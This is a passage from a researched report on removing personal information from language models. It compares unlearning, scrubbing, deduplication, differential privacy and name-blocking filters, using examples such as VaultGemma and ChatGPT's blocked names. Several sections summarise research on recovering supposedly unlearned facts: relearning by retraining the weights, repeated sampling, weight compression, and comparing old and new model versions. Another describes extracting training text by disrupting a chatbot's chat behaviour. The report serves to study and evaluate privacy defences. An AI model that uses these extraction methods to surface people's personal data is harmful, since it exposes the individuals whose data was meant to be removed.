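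Deeb and Roger tried this mainly on Llama 3 8B with gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. For facts from pretraining, the unlearned model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the original model achieved after the same retraining. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing accounts for part of this figure. For example, if the original model scored 80% and the unlearned one 70%, the ratio would be 88%. After correcting for a one-in-four chance of guessing right, it would be 82%, so most of the information would still be there.

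The result was different for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught it randomly generated birth years for invented people and then used unlearning methods to remove them. With either gradient difference or training on wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35% of the model's accuracy. A model that had never seen the birth years scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so the unlearned model did little better than guessing. The recovery rate after RMU was still high.

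Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse. If they are right, TOFU overstates how well unlearning would remove what a model learned about Aino in pretraining. But the pretraining facts they tested came from widely documented history and standard exams, and a rarely mentioned fact about a linguist may be easier to remove. The *Hubble* models, trained with and without invented biographies, would allow a better test.

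Other evidence suggests that unlearning hides information rather than removing it. Dorna and colleagues retrained unlearned models on the forget set and found that many learned the facts faster than a model never trained on them. They also cite a study in which compressing an unlearned model by storing its weights with fewer bits brought back signs of the text it was supposed to have lost. Compression adds no information about anyone, so the information must still have been in the unlearned model.

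The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) lists formal guarantees and resistance to relearning among the field's open problems. Deeb and Roger's test can't prove that a fact is gone, because an unlearning method might hide each fact in a different way. Retraining on some facts would then not expose the others.

### Whether hiding is enough

A landlord who types an applicant's name into a chatbot won't retrain the model or try hundreds of phrasings. If the model no longer mentions an old illness in reply to a plain question, the applicant is protected from that landlord, even if the model still contains the information. Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to reach may be sufficient for safety, although they consider erasure a stronger guarantee.

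The evidence partly supports this argument. When Rybak and colleagues tested seven unlearning methods, plain questions recovered between 0% and 4.75% of the forgotten answers, compared with 8% to 60% for adversarial ones. (Their model and judge differ from those of Gupta and colleagues, so the rates aren't comparable.)

However, asking plain questions repeatedly can recover more. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues found that almost all existing unlearning methods looked successful under greedy decoding, but sensitive information reliably resurfaced with sampling. A fact that never appears in a benchmark may therefore sometimes appear in an ordinary conversation. If unlearning reduces the chance of revealing a fact to 1 in 1,000 per answer, a single landlord will probably never see it, but someone probably will if thousands of people ask.

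If unlearning only hides information, a stalker who downloads the weights can retrain the model to recover it. However, Deeb and Roger's attack requires other facts that the developer unlearned at the same time, which someone looking for a single address may not have. Hiding the information also may not be enough to meet the EDPB's conditions for treating a model as anonymous.

### What a deletion request misses

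Even a method that perfectly erased its forget set would leave any data the developer had failed to include in that set. TOFU avoids this problem by supplying the complete set. Maini and colleagues name two main challenges in handling real requests, finding the right data and unlearning it.

Some of the missing data is in other people's texts. Aino can point the developer to her staff page, but she may not know about a former student's blog post that describes her divorce. A search for her name would miss the post if the student calls her only "my old supervisor", and might return pages about other people called Aino. None of the unlearning experiments described here tested how well a developer can find such texts. Researchers could test this by hiding facts about invented people in a large corpus, leaving names out of some texts, and giving the developer only what a person making a request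 would know.

Other facts remain because the model can work them out, as it might infer Aino's city from her institute's address. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) represented related facts as a network and found that a supposedly forgotten fact can still be inferred from the facts connected to it. Deleting the connected facts too would also remove information such as the institute's address, which isn't about Aino and which other users have good reason to ask for.

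If Quillfern asks for a username, a home town and an illness to be unlearned, the model might still recognize Quillfern's writing style. TOFU tests only answers to questions about people, and no published study seems to have tested whether unlearning stops a model from naming the author of a text. Researchers could test this by unlearning a consenting writer's comments and then asking the model who wrote some new ones. They would need to compare it with a model trained without the comments, because a model might also recognize the writer from passages other users had quoted. The same gap exists for beliefs, which a model might infer from comments the request didn't mention.

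Finally, a developer can't change copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Releasing an unlearned version could even draw attention to what was removed, because someone with both versions could ask them the same questions about Aino and look for answers that had become much less likely. This might work even if the new version were perfectly retrained without that information, because the old one would still contain it. Rybak and colleagues cite a 2025 study that extracted sensitive data even after exact unlearning, which is meant to leave no trace.

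## Keeping a person out before training, or blocking answers afterwards

Unlearning is meant to remove a person from a finished model. A developer can also clean the training data or limit what the model can retain from it during training, or block answers afterwards. The table shows what each approach is likely to remove or hide. Published tests mostly cover contact details, so the entries for style and beliefs are largely inferred.

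| Approach | Facts | Style | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing | Removes most names and contact details, but not facts told in ordinary prose | Remains, perhaps without the writer's name | Remain, perhaps without the writer's name |
| Deduplication | Makes repeated text harder to extract | Little effect, since a person's comments differ | Little effect |
| Differential privacy | Strong limit on facts that appear in one or two passages | Weak limit for prolific writers | Weak limit for prolific writers |
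| Filters and refusals | Hide some answers | Can stop a model from naming an author | Hide some answers |

### Scrubbing personal details

Scrubbing software finds personal details in training text and deletes them or replaces them with placeholders. The simplest tools search for patterns. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) tested four scrubber designs on 100 short synthetic documents containing 900 personal details. Pattern matching combined with a list of the documents' subjects caught 800. It missed all 100 referees' names, because a name has no fixed format and the referees weren't on the list. The three designs that included a trained model caught all 900 details.

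The trained models took 13 to 38 milliseconds per document, compared with 0.2 for patterns alone. But if web pages took as long as these documents, a thousand processors could scrub the 2.16 billion pages of a Common Crawl snapshot in about a day, so speed is a poor reason to rely on patterns.

Personal details are harder to filter out of real text. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that masks eight categories of personal details, and reported that it caught 98% of those details on a standard benchmark. In a less familiar domain, its F1 score was only 54% until further training raised it to 96%. Even a 2% miss rate would leave about 150,000 of the 7.6 million email addresses in C4 unmasked.

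Missing one copy of a personal detail does less harm if the filter catches the others. If Aino's home address appears on 100 pages and the filter misses 2% of them at random, about two copies remain, and a model is much less likely to memorize the address. But if the address has an unusual format, the filter may miss all 100 copies.

The eight categories cover names, postal and email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. None covers illnesses, jobs or opinions, and none is specifically for usernames, so Quillfern's comments might pass through with the username attached. OpenAI (2025) also says the filter separates public information, such as an official business address, from a private individual's contact details. Scrubbing should therefore protect Celeste's directory entry better than Aino's staff page, much of which the filter is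 designed to leave in place.

Scrubbing also makes a model less useful for some legitimate work. Furukawa and Oprea scrubbed medical and legal conversations before fine-tuning models on them. General performance fell only modestly, but the models became much more likely to write placeholders even when the user had supplied the real details, so a hospital's assistant might address a letter to "PERSON".

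### Removing duplicates and whole sources

OpenAI also says it excludes known personal-data aggregators from its training data. Excluding a site removes the facts, style and opinions found only there, so it could keep Celeste's phone number out altogether.

Deduplication removes repeated text, which models memorize much more readily than text they see once. In the Enron test by Makhlouf and colleagues, addresses that occurred once in the training data leaked at a rate of about one in 600. If every address had leaked at that rate after deduplication, the models would have produced about 144 addresses instead of 1,843. This is a rough estimate because the rate is based on only three leaks, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 30 to 420.

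Real deduplication would do less than this, because it removes repeated passages but leaves an address that appears in many different emails, as well as paraphrases. Five differently worded biographies of Aino would all remain, and varied wording best helps a model connect facts to a name.

Rewriting training text has the same weakness. OpenAI says it increasingly trains on synthetic data from its own models, which could dilute individual writing styles. But having a model paraphrase pages about Aino may make her easier to look up by name.

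### When removing one person exposes another

Changing the data about some people can also affect what a model reveals about others. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses from Enron into Wikipedia text, using each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They prompted the model with 25,000 ten-token snippets of web text and counted how many of the inserted addresses it produced.

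To study the effect of adding addresses, they trained ten models on progressively larger sets. The model trained on half of the addresses revealed 57, while the one trained on all of them revealed 283. Adding addresses usually made those already in the set easier to extract, by a factor of up to about 7.5.

They then deleted every address the model had revealed and fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data. The new model revealed addresses that the previous one hadn't. After four rounds of deletion and retraining, the same prompts extracted no more addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Chance differences between training runs didn't explain this, because models retrained without any deletions revealed fewer new addresses.

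The newly exposed addresses were already fairly predictable for the first model. Borkar and colleagues conclude that they had been close to being extractable from the start.

An address could also become extractable long after the model had trained on it, when later training text contained similar names. The researchers found 177 such cases. When they removed the overlapping text and retrained the model, only ten of the addresses could still be extracted. An audit that finds nothing about Aino may therefore be out of date after the next round of training, even if that round contains nothing about her.

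Some of these effects may come from better guessing. The researchers counted any generated address that was in the training data, including any the model guessed by combining a common name with a popular domain. A model trained on more addresses will probably guess correctly more often. Counting how often it produced real Enron addresses that it had never trained on would show how common these guesses are.

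### Limiting what training can retain

Differential privacy doesn't depend on finding personal details. It limits how much any one unit of data can change the trained model. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, give the standard definition. A training procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one unit, and any set S of possible outcomes. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) give stronger protection. The probabilities exist because training is random, and the guarantee also covers anything a user later gets the model to write.

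The usual method, DP-SGD, calculates at each training step how each unit would alter the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, sums the changes and adds random noise to the total.

The main example is VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights that Google trained this way from scratch. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

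Suppose Aino's eight-digit phone number appears in one sequence, and a model trained without that sequence would produce the number with a probability of one in 100 million. Since e² is about 7.4, training on the sequence can raise that probability to at most about one in 13.5 million. But the guarantee doesn't prevent inferences, such as guessing her native language from her name.

### Ten sequences about one person

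The guarantee weakens quickly when someone appears in several sequences. Chua and colleagues give the general rule for k units:

ε for the group = kε

δ for the group = δ × (e^(kε) − 1) ÷ (e^ε − 1)

The table applies this rule to the phone number.

| Sequences containing the number | ε | Highest probability the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 13.5 million |
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 250,000 |
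| 5 | 10 | 1 in 4,500 |
| 7 | 14 | 1 in 83 |
| 10 | 20 | No limit |

With ten sequences, e²⁰ is about 485 million, so the formula gives a maximum probability above 1, which sets no limit. Even one web page can remove much of the protection, because Google's training mixture could include a document up to seven times, though usually fewer than three, and each copy counted as a separate unit.

This is a worst-case limit, and the model may leak much less. Chua and colleagues note that tighter bounds exist for DP-SGD. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that noise can block learning well beyond what the guarantee requires. They trained a small GPT-2 model on invented facts. Without noise, it learned facts it saw once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε at 13 or lower, it learned none, not even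 those it saw 900 times in total.

A private model has to learn some repeated facts to be useful, though, and VaultGemma does. In announcing the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that it has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. This applies to repeated facts about Aino as well as to those about photosynthesis.

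### Testing VaultGemma

Google's researchers ran the standard 50-token prefix test on about a million training samples and found no matches, either exact or within a 10% margin of difference. By contrast, every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had some detectable memorization.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi point out that random samples mostly contain text that occurs once, which models rarely memorize. They instead tested 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8%.

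The guarantee weakens with each repetition, so these results don't contradict it. They don't isolate the effect of differential privacy, because Gemma 2 2B is about twice as large and Llama was trained on different data. Text repeated this many times is often harmless boilerplate, so 7.6% is not an estimate of how many people's details the model would leak.

Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 prompts asking for contact details, and two answers matched real people. They don't treat this as evidence of memorization. The prompts combined six templates with ten common first names, so only 60 were distinct, and greedy decoding gives the same answer each time a prompt is repeated. The two matches could therefore be the same answer counted twice.

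### What the protection costs

VaultGemma answered 11.2% of questions correctly on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, compared with 39.8% for the similarly sized Gemma 3 1B and 6.0% for GPT-2. Google puts VaultGemma's overall usefulness at about the level of non-private models from five years earlier. Some of the gap with Gemma 3 probably comes from Gemma 3's newer training recipe, since VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and recipe.

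Losing knowledge can lead a model to make false statements. Ramesh and colleagues had models write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, the checker found support for 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and about 50% of those from both Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, although its training ended before the articles existed. Human reviewers didn't always agree with the automatic checker, but in a related test they also found more unsupported claims from a model fine-tuned with differential privacy.

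Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. Someone who asks such a model about Celeste may be less likely to get her real phone number, but could still get a false one.

No larger model pretrained with differential privacy seems to have followed by December 2026. A 2026 conference talk by the VaultGemma team, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues), is about private fine-tuning, which doesn't protect anything the model memorized in pretraining.

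### Protecting a person instead of a passage

User-level differential privacy gives stronger protection by treating everything a person contributed as one unit, so D and D′ differ by all of one user's text. A developer can limit each user to k records and apply the group rule, or use a version of DP-SGD that averages the changes from a user's records and then limits the size of that average. Thousands of comments by Quillfern would then have no more influence on a training step than a single comment by someone else.

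Chua and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Enron emails, treating each sender as the unit of privacy. Senders had a median of two emails, but one had 5,049, so a guarantee per email would protect them very unequally. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so higher values mean worse predictions. With up to ten emails per sender, perplexity was 19.5 without a privacy guarantee, 28.5 with ε = 8 and 35.2 with ε = 1.

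Ganesh and Charles note in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (2025) that most research still protects single examples. Their own work, including *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024), concerns fine-tuning. A company may know which user supplied each fine-tuning record, but web pages rarely come with that information.

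Even perfect author labels wouldn't fully protect people from what others write about them. If a former student blogs about Aino's divorce, the post belongs to the student's unit, and ten such posts by ten people could still teach the model about it. Protecting Aino would require grouping every text that refers to her, including those that don't name her. Many texts would belong to several people's groups. The developer would also have to build an index linking people to everything written about them, which would itself be a serious privacy risk. OpenAI says it doesn't link training data to individual identities.

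### Refusals and blocked names

A filter checks a prompt or an answer and can stop the conversation, but it runs outside the model, so it leaves the weights unchanged. Refusal training changes the weights, but it teaches the model to decline a request rather than removing the information. Another prompt may still extract the information, as when researchers got GPT-3.5 Turbo to output training text by disrupting its chat behaviour.

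OpenAI says it trains its models to decline requests for private or sensitive information about people, even when that information is publicly available. People can also ask OpenAI to remove verifiable personal data from its models' outputs. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, includes a commitment to "safeguarding individuals' privacy". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes made to that document in an August update, none of which concerns private individuals.

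Such policies don't show how often a model actually refuses. In the authorship tests by Desai and colleagues, refusals depended heavily on the wording of the request and where the model was used.

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT ended conversations with an error when certain names came up. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that including David Mayer's name anywhere in a prompt caused the error, as did the names of two law professors. Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, noted that OpenAI's API was unaffected. The block was therefore in the ChatGPT apps, and developers could still ask about the same people through the API.

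Another blocked name belonged to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened in 2023 to sue OpenAI for defamation over false statements by ChatGPT. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* reports that a reader noticed the block about a month after the threat. OpenAI soon unblocked David Mayer, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that other names still triggered the error and that OpenAI wouldn't explain why.

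For someone facing a false accusation, a block has an advantage over deleting training data because it works even if the model invented the claim. But it also affects everyone else with the same name, and ZME Science points out that Brian Hood is a very common one. The block could have ended a conversation in which another Brian Hood pasted in his CV for editing, or one in which a student was summarizing an article that mentioned any Brian Hood.

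A narrower filter could block only answers that combine the name with a particular detail, such as a town or an accusation. As with in-context unlearning, the developer would have to keep a record of those details, and the filter could miss a paraphrase. A visible block can also attract attention. In 2024, people went looking for other names that produced the error.

Filters that look for a person's name do little to stop a model from reproducing that person's style or beliefs when the name doesn't appear. An output filter could stop a chatbot from identifying Quillfern as the author of a letter, but not from imitating Quillfern's comments for someone who pasted in a few samples, or from predicting the opinions of "the gardener who opposed the bypass".
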